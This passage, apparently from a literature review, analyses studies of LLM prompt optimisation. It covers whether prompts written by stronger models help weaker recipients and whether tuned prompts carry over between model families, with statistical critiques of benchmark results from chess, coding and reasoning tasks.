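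Tan and colleagues do not report the prompt-writing models' own accuracy in this comparison, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of accuracy from that of size. But larger models in a family are usually more accurate, and if that holds here, accuracy predicted prompt quality no better than size did. The result is less informative because scores were low. Most of the strategies also did not follow the required format, so some of the differences may come from formatting rather than the advice.

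Accuracy also becomes less useful for predicting prompt quality as scores approach 100%. On the cipher task, o3-mini scored 97.4% at its medium reasoning setting and 98.4% at its high one, a difference of six questions in 625. Those scores would not show any difference in how well the two explain the cipher. Several BIG-Bench Hard tasks, such as evaluating true-or-false expressions, are already too easy to separate strong models.

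A prompt can be useful without containing a method. In *Spurious Prompts*, Qwen3.5-27B searched for prompts that never mentioned the task. For three of the four recipients, these beat the prompts from PromptWizard, an optimiser that describes the task. When Qwen3.5-27B was also the recipient, it averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks with the unrelated prompts and 68.0% with PromptWizard's. The search picked prompts by testing them, so the writer's knowledge of mathematics or medicine cannot explain the result. In this kind of search, a writer's accuracy on the task may be a poor predictor of how well its prompts work.

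### A test that could settle the question

No study appears to have properly compared task accuracy and parameter count as predictors of the quality of task-level prompts. Such a comparison would need many prompt-writing models from different families, all with published parameter counts, and a fixed set of other models to receive the prompts. Each writer would produce several prompts per task without testing them, so that trial and error can't make up for a weak writer. Ideally, the comparison would leave out models trained specifically to write prompts, since a small one can write far better prompts than its accuracy or size would suggest.

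The most informative comparisons would be between prompt-writing models that are similar in accuracy but not size, or in size but not accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large 2 had almost identical baseline accuracy on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks (82.09% and 82.03%), but Mistral Large 2 has nearly twice as many parameters. If size matters apart from accuracy, the larger model in pairs like this should usually write better prompts. Mistral Small 2 and Mistral Small 3 are similar in size but differ in accuracy, and the more accurate model in such pairs should usually write better prompts if accuracy is the better predictor.

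Researchers would measure each writer's accuracy on questions that play no other part in the study, using the same complete instruction for every model. They could then fit

S(w) = a + b × A(w) + c × log N(w) + error

where S(w) is the average gain that writer w brings to the recipients, A(w) is its accuracy and N(w) is its parameter count. For mixture-of-experts models, they would need to try both the total count and the number of parameters in use for each word. The claim predicts that b is clearly positive and that c is close to zero. A stricter check would leave out one writer at a time and predict its score from the others, once using accuracy alone and once using size alone.

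The sample size in this test is the number of writers, so testing eight writers on 10,000 questions each would measure those eight very precisely but still leave a sample of eight. If the true correlations matched those in the eight-model calculation, a study would need about 20 writers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them. If they matched those from the 24 tutors, the study would need nearly 40. Both estimates assume unrelated models, so a study with several writers from each family would need more.

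Looking at tasks separately would provide a further test. A model's size is the same for every task, but its accuracy is not. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, beats GPT-4o mini on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks and loses to it on the cipher. If accuracy is what matters, each model should write the better prompts where it is the more accurate of the two. With many writers and tasks, researchers could fit

g(w, t) = writer effect + task effect + b × A(w, t) + error

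where g(w, t) is the average gain from writer w's prompts on task t, and A(w, t) is the writer's accuracy on that task. The writer effect absorbs size and anything else that stays the same across tasks, and the task effect allows for some tasks being easier to improve than others. A positive b would mean that writers do better on the tasks they are unusually good at.

Such a study need not be expensive. If 40 models each wrote five prompts for each of 23 tasks, and four recipient models used every prompt to answer 25 questions, the study would need 460,000 answers. The recipients can be small models, which are cheap to run. Llama 3.1 8B accounted for about $3 of the total cost of Chen and colleagues' experiments.

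## When a stronger model's prompt fails to help a weaker one

A prompt from a stronger model often helps a weaker one, but it can also make no difference or lower the weaker model's score. There is only weak evidence for the common explanation that small models cannot handle long, detailed instructions. In the studies below, prompts seem to have failed more often because the recipient had no room to carry out the advice or because the optimiser never checked that the final prompt was better than the original.

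### A test on chess puzzles

The most direct recent test is the chess study that Lesort and colleagues published in October 2026. They took 1,118 puzzles from the website Lichess and kept 559 for the final test. Each puzzle has one to five positions. The recipient gets each position separately, as text with a list of the legal moves, and solves the puzzle only if it picks the right move every time. The starting prompt was a one-sentence request for the best move.

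The writer, Gemini 3.5 Flash, solved 55.40% of the test puzzles, while the eight recipients solved between 5.84% and 31.90%. Of the four optimisers that used the writer, COPRO changes only the instruction, GEPA's prompts in this study were mostly instructions, and SIMBA and MIPROv2 can combine instructions with worked examples. The other two optimisers, BFS and BRS, show what a recipient gains from worked examples alone.

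The table gives the average gain, in points, over three runs for four of the optimisers. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain, and "unchanged" means the optimiser returned the starting prompt every time.

| Recipient | Baseline accuracy | BRS (examples only) | COPRO | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5.84% | −0.89 | 0.00 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.27% | 1.50* | 0.42* | 2.03* | Not run |
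| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.47% | 1.31* | 0.65* | 1.97* | 0.89* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.63% | −0.42 | Unchanged | 0.65 | −0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.49% | 0.36 | 0.30 | 1.79* | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.30% | 6.91* | 2.80 | 0.71 | 7.57* |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.72% | Unchanged | −0.77 | −0.24 | Unchanged |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.90% | −1.31 | Unchanged | 0.30 | 0.84 |

Four models gained significantly from at least one optimiser, and Flash Lite gained the most, at 7.57 points. GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark did not gain significantly from any of the six optimisers. Being weak does not explain these failures, because GPT-4o mini was the weakest recipient but Luna and Muse Spark were the two strongest.

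The smaller gains may not be real. Lesort and colleagues tested each result at the 5% level without adjusting for the number of tests. If no prompt had helped, about two of the 43 changed conditions would still have looked significant. Fourteen did, too many to explain by chance, but DeepSeek's success rests on only one of them.

The tests also reflect only the variation between runs on the same 559 puzzles. If a new prompt changes the result on 10% of puzzles, the choice of puzzles adds a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a two-point gain could well disappear on a new set. Flash Lite's gain of 7.57 points is much more likely to persist, since it would be about four standard errors even if its prompts changed the result on 20% of puzzles. That estimate is probably a little too high, though, because it is the best of six results on the test puzzles.

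Better puzzle scores did not clearly lead to better play. Lesort and colleagues had Flash Lite, DeepSeek and Qwen play up to ten moves against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, from ten starting positions, and compared each move with Stockfish's choice. By this measure, all three models played slightly better moves on average with the optimised prompts, but none of the improvements was statistically significant. Qwen lost by checkmate in 14 of 30 games with the starting prompt and in nine with the optimised one, a difference that could also be due to chance.

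### Why the written instructions added so little

Flash Lite's large gain is poor evidence that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote it good instructions. SIMBA's prompts for Flash Lite averaged 930 characters, about 78% of which were worked examples. One of the three prompts contains no new instructions, only the starting sentence and three solved positions. BFS and BRS, which use no writer model, raised Flash Lite's score by 6.08 and 6.91 points. The difference between those gains and SIMBA's is small enough to be noise.

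GEPA relied much more on the writer's instructions. It raised scores by about two points for each of the three recipients it helped significantly, with prompts averaging 2,100 to 3,100 characters. Its longest prompts, at about 3,600 characters, were for Claude Haiku 4.5, which gained 0.65 points.

But GEPA's long prompts did little harm either. If long instructions had overwhelmed the weaker recipients, their scores should have fallen noticeably, but the largest loss with GEPA was 0.24 points, for Luna. Luna also had the largest loss in the whole study, 8.5 points, with BFS, which added only examples.

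A likelier explanation is that most recipients could not follow the advice because the required format was a single move without any reasoning. With the starting prompt, five of the eight recipients wrote only 12 to 15 tokens per position, barely enough for the move, and Jev chose from the list without writing anything. Gemini 3.5 Flash, by contrast, used about 944 tokens per position. A model told to examine every check and capture cannot work through them in writing if it has to name its move at once. Luna and Muse Spark did reason at length, and they may already have been doing what the prompts recommended.

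### Do smaller models gain more?

A stronger model's instructions helped much more on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, where the recipient models could reason step by step before answering. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o write prompts for three Llama 3.1 models and concluded that smaller recipients benefit more, but the smallest model benefited less when measured by the share of errors removed.

A third measure is the odds of a correct answer, or the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones. For example, if a model goes from 50% to 60% correct, its odds rise from 1 to 1.5, an increase of 50%.

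| Recipient | Gain, GPT-4o's prompts | Share of errors removed | Increase in odds | Gain, own prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.88 | 21% | 42% | 3.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.33 | 30% | 52% | 6.90 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.95 | 26% | 42% | 3.48 |

Measured by odds, the 8B and 405B models benefited equally and the 70B model slightly more. Because each of the three measures ranks the models differently, these results give no reason to think that small models benefit more or less than large ones.

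The comparison with each model's own prompts is more informative. The 8B model scored 4.6 points higher with GPT-4o's prompts than with its own, the only difference clearly larger than chance would produce. That difference would be about two and a half standard errors even if the two sets of prompts led to different results on 20% of the questions.

The 8B model could evidently follow instructions from a much stronger model, and its main weakness was writing them. However, a stronger model's prompts do not always help a smaller one. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite did worse with prompts from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model.

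### The argument that long prompts overwhelm small models

*Rethinking Prompt Optimizers* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that prompts written by strong models overload weak ones. It argues that large models write wordy prompts full of instructions, which cause models with fewer than 13 billion parameters to miss the main point or reason too much.

The illustrations from Zhu and colleagues are weak evidence. In one, two 7B models were given GPT-4's improved version of a prompt asking for a haiku about the ocean. Both wrote the haiku, but Llama 2 7B added an explanation of it and Tulu 2 7B began by describing what a haiku is. DeepSeek-R1, which marked the answers, criticised only the extra text. Zhu and colleagues do not show what the two models wrote when given the original prompt, so the models may have added extra text then too.

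Their results table is a better test of the argument and mostly contradicts it. It includes FIPO, a 70B writer trained on prompts from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4; BPO, a 7B writer trained on prompts from GPT-3.5; and MePO, the 7B writer that Zhu and colleagues propose as a remedy. All three rewrite each question separately. The scores are averages over five datasets: two sets of school science questions (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge), GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard and PiQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

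| Recipient | Original question | Rewritten by the recipient | BPO (7B) | FIPO (70B) | MePO (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.43 | 31.06 | 29.91 | 30.41 | 31.82 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.79 | 61.84 | 58.34 | 62.38 | 63.48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32.15 | 33.47 | 35.59 | 34.02 | 38.17 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 41.05 | 42.92 | 43.84 | 45.97 | 48.37 |
| Qwen2 7B | 69.67 | 71.29 | 71.47 | 72.89 | 74.37 |
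| Llama 3 8B | 48.77 | 51.45 | 52.96 | 53.15 | 57.07 |

FIPO, the largest writer, raised the average score of each of the six recipients by 1.0 to 4.9 points and improved 29 of the 30 individual scores. The exception was Llama 3.2 1B on ARC-Easy, which fell from 27.0% to 25.2%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so that model could hardly do the task with any prompt. The largest loss, 6.5 points for Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, came from BPO, one of the small writers.

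Zhu and colleagues compare FIPO's rewrites with the recipient models' own to show that FIPO overwhelms small models. FIPO's rewrites did worse on some datasets, such as ARC-Easy with Llama 3 8B, where they scored 2.9 points lower. So another model's rewrite can help less than the recipient's own, but the recipient still scored higher with it than with the original question. On average, FIPO's rewrites beat the recipient's own for five of the six models.

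FIPO is also a doubtful example of a strong writer. It was built from Tulu 2 70B, which averaged 66.0% on the original questions, while Qwen2 7B, a recipient one-tenth its size, averaged 69.7%. A fair test of the overload argument would need a writer clearly more capable than every recipient.

### MePO, a small writer trained for clarity

To find out what makes a prompt effective, Zhu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B rewrite 5,000 questions five times each and answer every version. DeepSeek-R1 scored the answers out of 10. Where two versions of a question led to scores more than four points apart, it also explained why one version was better. From these explanations and earlier research, Zhu and colleagues chose four qualities for a prompt:

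- Clarity, so that the recipient knows exactly what a good answer requires.
- Precise wording.
- Brief guidance on how to reason about the question.
- Preservation of everything in the original.

They then had Qwen2.5-7B rewrite a large set of prompts with these qualities in mind. They kept a rewrite if it led to an answer that scored above 8 and beat the answer already in the dataset. This left about 40,000 pairs of prompts, each with a preferred version c and a rejected original r. They trained MePO, which starts as a copy of Qwen2.5-7B, to favour the preferred versions by minimising

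L = −average of log σ(βΔ)

Δ = log [M(c | x) / M₀(c | x)] − log [M(r | x) / M₀(r | x)]

Here x is the request to the writer, M is the writer during training, and M₀ is its untrained copy. M(c | x) is the probability that the writer produces c when given x. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as Δ rises, so training makes the preferred prompt more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under M₀.

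The selection of training pairs has a flaw. Qwen2.5-7B answered the rewritten prompts, but many of the answers to the originals came from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. A rewrite could therefore pass the selection because a better model had answered it, even if the new wording made no difference.

MePO nevertheless had the highest average for all six recipients, beating the original questions by 2.4 to 8.3 points and FIPO by 1.1 to 4.2 points. Some of this gain probably comes from clearer wording, but some may come from prompts that contain part of the solution. In one GSM8K problem, a computer restarts 40% of the way through a download, which then has to begin again. MePO's version gives most of the solution by telling the recipient to add the time before the interruption, the length of the interruption and the time for the complete second download.

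A rewrite can also change the question. Another problem mentions 2% interest on phones bought in monthly instalments but doesn't specify whether the interest is monthly or total. MePO's version specifies that it is total, which makes the problem clearer for the recipient but relies on a guess that could have been wrong.

Even without training, recipients that rewrote questions for themselves scored about 2.4 points higher on average when the request included the four qualities. This average covers the four datasets other than BIG-Bench Hard, whose tasks Zhu and colleagues appear to have averaged differently in this experiment. MePO's rewrites added another 2.3 points. Part of that gain may come from MePO's starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, which probably writes better than most of the recipients.

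MePO is a fairly strong small model that writes prompts for mostly weaker models, so it isn't a case of weak models doing better without help from stronger ones. Its success suggests that the prompt-writing model's size matters less than what it has learned to put in a prompt.

### Cases where a strong writer did harm

Other studies did find large losses with prompts written by strong models. *Minstrel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to write prompts divided into sections, such as a role, constraints and a workflow. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.58% on GSM8K with one of these prompts, compared with 50.11% with a handwritten prompt of the same kind and 74.75% with a handwritten prompt based on a different template.

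The Llama model did better with GPT-4 Turbo's prompts than with any of the handwritten ones on GPQA, which is much harder than GSM8K, and on IFEval, a test of following instructions. This is evidence against Wang and colleagues' suggestion that complex prompts disturb weaker models when the task is hard. The model can solve three quarters of the arithmetic problems, so it is unlikely to lose that ability because of a long prompt. More likely, it gave many of its answers in a form that the marking program did not recognise, as GPT-4o did in the study by Galeone and colleagues. GPT-4o mini's scores on the same problems also ranged from 13% to 65% depending on the prompt.

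Wang and colleagues also tested structured prompts on Qwen1.5 models of different sizes. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, did worse with these prompts than without them, while larger models generally benefited. This is some evidence that complex prompts can hurt very small models. Ordinary users wrote the prompts, so the problem is not specific to prompts from strong writers.

*PROPEL* (Mayilvaghanan, Nathan and Kumar, 2025) reports the most consistent losses. GPT-4 wrote prompts for five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the existing optimisers OPRO, PromptWizard and APO, the last of which has the writer criticise a prompt and then edit it. The tasks were summarising conversations, extracting facts from them and answering questions in a chat. Of the 75 scores, 51 were lower with the optimised prompts than with the originals.

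| Recipient | Scores that fell, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 |
| Flan-T5 3B | 12 |
| Mistral 7B | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10 |

The smallest model did worst, but the two largest did worse than Llama 3.2 3B, so size alone does not explain the pattern. The way Mayilvaghanan and colleagues ran the optimisers probably contributed. Each search used only ten training examples and produced one new prompt per round for up to ten rounds. They evaluated the last prompt, even if an earlier one or the original was better. In the chess study, by contrast, 21 of 141 runs returned the starting prompt because the optimiser found nothing better.

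### Signs of a poor fit

The clearest sign that a prompt does not suit a recipient is a score below the baseline on new questions. A milder sign is that the recipient beats the baseline but scores lower than it does with its own prompt. This may have happened to Llama 3.1 70B with GPT-4o's prompts, although the difference was small enough to be chance.

The weaker model's answers often show what went wrong. If a more lenient grading program accepts many more of them, the problem is their format. If the answers discuss the instructions or add unrequested explanations, the model may be confusing the task with the advice about it. If they start well but lose track of the steps, the procedure may be too long for the model to follow.

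Sometimes no prompt is likely to help. GPT-4o mini solved about 33 of the 559 chess puzzles with the starting prompt, and none of the six optimisers improved that result meaningfully. When several different methods all fail, the model probably lacks the ability the task requires, at least in the format allowed. Letting it reason before answering, or using a better model, is then more promising than rewriting the prompt again.

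### Repairing the prompt

Shortening a prompt lowers the cost of each call but may not improve accuracy. When *ESPO* forced GEPA to write shorter prompts, the average score barely changed. In *PROPEL*, one of the prompts that APO produced for Llama 3.2 1B was only about 35 words long. The original prompt was an instruction to summarise how well a customer service agent had performed, including whether the agent had followed the guidelines. APO changed this to an instruction to write a compliment and left out the guidelines. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues' own method produced a prompt of roughly 240 words, nearly three times as long as the original. Across the five summarisation prompts from their own data, APO lowered the model's score by an average of 3.2 points, while their method raised it by 22.7.

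A shorter version should therefore keep the task, the required format and any facts the recipient needs, and cut repetition and general advice first. Comparing the long and short versions on both a weak and a strong recipient would also test whether long prompts overload weak models. If they do, the weak recipient should gain more from the cut. None of the studies described here made that comparison.

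There is stronger evidence for showing the writer how the recipient behaves. In *PROPEL*, GPT-4 first rewrites the starting prompt in 50 different styles, such as a bulleted list, a single sentence or a set of numbered steps. The recipient tries each version on ten examples. The writer then receives separate lists of the styles that worked well and those that worked badly, along with up to ten earlier prompts, their scores and a summary of what was wrong with the answers.

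Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested these lists on a summarisation task. The table shows how much the recipient's score changed. GPT-4o scored the summaries on a five-point scale, and the researchers converted the scores to percentages.

| Lists given to the writer | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22.67 | 14.17 |
| None | 1.67 | 5.14 |
| Random styles | 7.62 | 4.86 |
| Good and bad styles swapped | −6.74 | −7.84 |

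Correct lists added 21 points for the smaller model and 9 for the larger one, compared with no lists. The gains fell to 13.8 and 10.1 points when the writer received only the latest prompt with its score and feedback, without the earlier attempts.

These figures may not hold elsewhere. The researchers work for Observe.AI, and the summarisation task used only five prompts and the company's private customer service data. Galeone and colleagues found almost no benefit from giving the writer the recipient's size and family, but their writer already had the recipient's wrong answers. A writer probably needs evidence of how the particular recipient responds.

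The last step is to test the repaired prompt against the original on new questions, and to keep the original if the new prompt does no better. Ten questions are far too few. If the two prompts lead to different results on a fifth of the questions, an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between them requires about 630 questions.

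## Whether gains carry over between model families

Studies seem to disagree on whether a company that switches model providers can keep its prompts. Instructions that a strong model wrote without testing them have mostly helped models from other families too, but prompts tuned on one model have had mixed effects on others. A prompt carried over from another model can beat the baseline and still fall well short of the best prompt for the new model.

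### Instructions written without a tuning model

The clearest success comes from Strategy-Induct. On the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, Chen and colleagues used the most capable prompt writer from each of four families (Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 2.0 Pro Exp and GPT-4o) and report that each one's prompts improved models from other families.

In their discussion, Chen and colleagues report gains for five pairs of standard models from different families, three with GPT-4o as the writer and two with GPT-4o as the recipient. Prompts borrowed from the writer added 5.5 points on average, versus 4.1 for the recipients' own prompts, and did better in four of the five pairs. The pairs were chosen as illustrations, so these averages may overstate the benefit of borrowing. Still, there is no sign that switching families reduced the gains.

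Two features of the experiment made success likely. The models writing the prompts had no access to any model's answers, so they could not tailor an instruction to one model's mistakes. The short-label baseline also left out part of the task, and an instruction that states the missing part can help any model that receives it.

### Seven chess prompts

The chess study tested prompts that an optimiser had tuned, each on a single model. For each of seven models, Lesort and colleagues took the prompt with the best single score on the test puzzles and ran it unchanged on the other seven models. The eighth model, GPT-5.6 Luna, supplied no prompt because its best prompt was the one it started with. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the prompt writer in every case, so only the model used for tuning varied.

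Of the 49 pairs, 31 improved, 16 got worse and two did not change. Chance would produce a split that uneven about 4% of the time if the pairs were independent, but they are not, because each recipient's results share one baseline and each prompt appears seven times.

Much of the imbalance comes from the prompt tuned on Jev 1.13, which helped all seven other models. Without it, the count is 24 improvements and 16 losses, which chance alone would produce more than a quarter of the time.

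The gains from Jev's prompt ranged from 0.18 points, which is one puzzle out of 559, to 3.10 points. The largest was for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which rose from 14.49% to 17.59%. That is higher than the 16.28% DeepSeek averaged with the GEPA prompts tuned on DeepSeek itself. But if the prompt changed the result on 10% of the puzzles, a gain of 3.10 points is about 2.3 standard errors. Among 49 independent pairs, at least one gain that large would appear by chance about 40% of the time.

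By contrast, the prompt tuned on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite brought the largest gain to that model and lowered the scores of five of the seven others.

The two prompts probably contained very different things. Lesort and colleagues publish the mean m and standard deviation s of three runs for each optimiser, which is enough to narrow down where each prompt came from. With three runs, the best one must satisfy

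m + s/√3 ≤ best run ≤ m + 2s/√3

GEPA's best run for Jev must have been at least 9.57%, and no other optimiser's can have been above 9.34%, so Jev's prompt came from GEPA. GEPA's prompts in this study were mostly written instructions. Flash Lite's prompt must have come from SIMBA, BRS or MIPROv2, whose prompts for Flash Lite were largely solved positions.

Flash Lite also benefited little from borrowed prompts. None produced a statistically significant gain, whereas SIMBA raised its score by 7.57 points. By the same calculation, at least five of the six prompts it borrowed came from GEPA or COPRO, so they were mainly instructions. Neither optimiser had helped Flash Lite significantly when tuning prompts on it directly. Flash Lite seems to benefit from examples but not much from instructions, whichever model they were written for.

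Lesort and colleagues list four models that gained significantly from borrowed prompts: Qwen3.8 27B, Jev, DeepSeek and Claude Haiku 4.5. The result for Haiku means little, because Haiku gave identical answers on every run and the researchers therefore marked any difference from its baseline as significant, even one puzzle.

### A matrix in which most prompts did not help

The evidence against transfer comes from an appendix to *Surrogate Fidelity*, which reports that models lost an average of 1.4 points when using prompts tuned on one another. The study covered 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The researchers ran GEPA separately for each model, with 20 rounds of 20 questions each, and then tested every resulting prompt on every model with 400 new questions from the ANLI benchmark.

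The models that supplied these prompts were the tuning models, which may not have written them. The appendix lists GPT-5.2 as the writer for a related GEPA run on GPT-4.1, which produced ten prompts for another experiment. It does not list the writer for the 11 runs behind the matrix, though GPT-5.2 is the most likely candidate. If GPT-5.2 did write those prompts, this matrix also compares tuning models rather than writers.

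The average loss is small. A borrowed prompt changed about 38 of a recipient's 400 answers (9.6%), so the result for a single pair has a standard error of up to 1.5 points. The average over 110 pairs is more reliable, although every pair uses the same questions. It is safer to conclude that borrowed prompts brought no general benefit than that they did consistent harm.

Another measurement in the appendix helps explain this. For each question, the researchers recorded how strongly a model favoured one answer over another and how far that preference moved when they replaced the baseline prompt. They then measured how closely the shifts caused by the same prompt matched between two models on the same questions. A value of 1 would mean that one model's shifts perfectly predicted the other's, and 0 would mean that they didn't predict them at all.

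| Prompts given to both models | All pairs | Llama pairs | Qwen pairs | The two GPT models | Pairs from different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 | 0.092 | 0.204 | 0.030 | 0.095 | 0.080 |
| The best prompts for particular models | 0.044 | 0.113 | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.038 |

Agreement between models is low everywhere, so a prompt's effect on one model's answer to a question is a poor predictor of its effect on another's. Belonging to the same family made some difference for the Llama models and almost none for the Qwen models.

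The new prompts had one common effect, making the models' preferences more alike overall. On the same scale, agreement between models rose from 0.385 with the baseline prompt to about 0.48, whether the models shared a prompt or each used its own. Clearer instructions may have led the models to interpret the task more similarly without making them more accurate.

### The transfer gap

A gain over the baseline doesn't show how much better a recipient could do with a prompt of its own. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, therefore compare a borrowed prompt with the recipient's best one. (They are a different group from the one behind *Minstrel*.) Let s be the model on which a prompt was tuned and r the recipient, and let p*ₛ and p*ᵣ be the best prompts for each. The transfer gap is

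Δ(s → r) = A(r, p*ₛ) − A(r, p*ᵣ)

where A is the recipient's accuracy, as before. The gap cannot be above zero if p*ᵣ really is the recipient's best prompt. In practice nobody knows the best prompt, so Wang and colleagues use the best one that their own optimiser finds.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Llama 3.1 70B scored 68.70% with the prompt tuned on GPT-5, 10.77 points lower than the 79.47% it scored with its own tuned prompt. It also scored 68.70% with the default prompt, so the borrowed prompt gave no improvement. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5, which scored 96.95% with Llama's prompt and 99.39% with its own, a difference of four problems. Both gaps are probably somewhat too large, because the search for each model's own prompt appears to have used 50 of the test problems.

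A borrowed prompt can also beat the baseline but still leave a wide gap. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software faults to repair, and TravelPlanner, which has 180 trips to plan under constraints. The borrowed prompt was tuned on o4-mini for SWE-bench Verified and on GPT-4o for TravelPlanner. The last column shows results after GPT-5 adapted the borrowed prompt to the recipient.

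| Task | Recipient | Default prompt | Borrowed prompt | Adapted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | o3 | 32.0% | 33.4% | 46.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Llama 3.1 70B | 6.6% | 7.6% | 8.8% |
| TravelPlanner | o3 | 1.67% | 3.33% | 7.22% |
| TravelPlanner | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.56% | 1.67% | 3.33% |

On SWE-bench, the borrowed prompt raised o3's score by 1.4 points, and the adapted prompt raised it by another 12.6. The borrowed prompt therefore fell at least 12.6 points short of o3's best prompt, which must be at least as good as the adapted one. A test without the adapted prompt would have recorded a slight success. Wang and colleagues report the improvement from 33.4% to 46.0% as 27.39%, but their formula gives 37.7%.

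The other rows are much weaker evidence. On SWE-bench, Llama's scores with the borrowed and adapted prompts differ by six repairs out of 500. On TravelPlanner, o3 produced three acceptable plans with the default prompt, six with the borrowed prompt and 13 with the adapted one. In a harder version of that test, where the model also has to gather the information, o3 produced three acceptable plans with the default prompt and one with the borrowed prompt.

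In the best-known example from *PromptBridge*, o3 scores 92.27% on HumanEval with GPT-4o's prompt and 98.37% with its own. Wang and colleagues note elsewhere that this GPT-4o prompt can be regarded as the default, so the 6.1-point gap mostly measures what tuning adds to an ordinary prompt.

Moving prompts within a family did not remove the gap. Wang and colleagues also moved tuned prompts from Llama 3.1 70B to 8B and from Qwen3-32B to Qwen3-8B. They report that the receiving models did best with their own prompts in nearly all cases, with relative losses of up to 50–70% on xCodeEval, a set of 106 harder programming problems. These percentages can exaggerate the damage because small models solve few of the problems. For example, Llama 3.1 8B solved about seven with the default prompt.

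### Adapting a prompt to a new model

PromptBridge is a method for narrowing the gap without tuning a new prompt for every task. It has three stages:

1. An optimiser finds a good prompt for the old model and another for the new model on each of 54 practice tasks, all of them in programming.
2. GPT-5 reads these pairs of prompts and summarises how the new model's prompts tend to differ from the old model's.
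3. For a new task, GPT-5 receives the old model's prompt and the summary, and rewrites the prompt accordingly.

The summary is only useful if the differences between two models' prompts are similar from task to task. To check, Wang and colleagues used a small language model to represent the meaning of each prompt as a list of numbers. They subtracted the old model's list from the new model's and compared the results across five programming benchmarks. The differences pointed in broadly similar directions. This is encouraging, but the differences could be similar across tasks without affecting accuracy.

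A simpler alternative is to give GPT-5 the old prompt and the new model's name, then ask it to write a better version. The table compares the two methods with leaving GPT-4o's prompt unchanged, using scores averaged over five programming benchmarks.

| Recipient | GPT-4o's prompt | Simple rewrite by GPT-5 | PromptBridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 63.5% | 62.7% | 69.0% |
| o4-mini | 65.1% | 67.8% | 70.7% |
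| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.2% | 40.6% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.6% | 38.9% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.5% | 30.2% | 29.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.1% | 44.8% | 45.0% |

PromptBridge raised the average score of all six recipient models, by 4.5 points overall. The simple rewrite added 2.3 points, so about half of PromptBridge's gain may come simply from having a strong model rewrite the prompt. GPT-4o's prompt is again close to a default, so the table shows how well the methods improve an ordinary prompt more than how well they adapt one tuned on another model.

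PromptBridge's adapted prompts scored close to prompts tuned directly on the recipient model, and sometimes higher. With directly tuned prompts, o3 averaged 69.8%, less than a point above its PromptBridge score, and o4-mini averaged 68.0%, 2.7 points below its PromptBridge score. An optimiser's prompt can therefore fall short of the model's best prompt, and measuring a transfer gap against it can understate the gap.

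The result depends heavily on which model rewrites the prompt. When the recipient was Llama 3.1 70B, the average over HumanEval and xCodeEval was 45.0% with the unchanged prompt and 52.2% when GPT-5 wrote the summary and rewrote the prompt. The average was 50.2% when Qwen3-32B wrote the summary and GPT-5 rewrote the prompt, but 36.9% when Qwen3-32B did both. GPT-5's simple rewrite, without any summary, averaged 51.1%, so for this recipient the 54 practice tasks added about a point, which is too little to distinguish from chance on 270 problems.

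### Why some prompts carry over and others do not

A likely explanation is that guidance about the task helps almost any model, while a correction for one model's errors helps only models that make the same errors. For example, a rule against code-block markers raised GPT-4o's score in the experiments by Galeone and colleagues, but it would not help a model that never adds them.

The main results broadly fit.

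| Study | Tuning model | Baseline | Effect of borrowed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | None | A short label | The strongest writer in each family helped other families |
| Lesort and colleagues | Seven chess recipients | A one-sentence request | 31 gains, 16 losses, two unchanged |
| Wang and colleagues, SWE-bench | o4-mini | The default prompt of a coding agent | Gains of 1.4 and 1.0 points |
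| *Surrogate Fidelity* | Eleven models | A less structured system prompt | An average loss of 1.4 points |

Prompts written without a tuning model carried over best, but differences in the baselines could account for much of this pattern. A borrowed prompt can improve a lot on a bare label but only a little on a prompt that already explains the task. On MMLU-Pro, for instance, even a model's own Strategy-Induct prompts added so little that there would have been almost no gain to carry over to another model.

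The chess prompts allow a better comparison, because the task, the writer and the baseline were the same for all of them. GEPA received different feedback for unreadable replies, illegal moves and legal but wrong moves. Jev chose from the legal moves, so it could make only the last kind of error. The feedback for that error was to look again at checks, captures, threats and the opponent's replies, which is advice for any chess player. The prompt built from this feedback was unlikely to include corrections for habits peculiar to Jev, and it was the only one that helped every other model.

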